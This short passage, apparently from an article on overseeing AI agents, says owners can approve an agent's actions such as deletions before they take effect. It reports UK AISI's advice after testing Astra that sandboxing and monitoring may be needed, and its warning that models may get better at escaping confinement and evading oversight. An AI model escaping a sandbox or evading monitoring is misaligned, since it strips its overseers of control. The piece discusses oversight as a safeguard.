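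Few owners could do that, but they can check the decision before it takes effect. A person who has to approve the deletion doesn't need to predict whether the agent will ask for it. After testing Astra, UK AISI suggested that sandboxing (confining an agent to a sealed-off system) and monitoring may be needed on top of the model's standard safeguards. It warned that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping confinement and harder to oversee.
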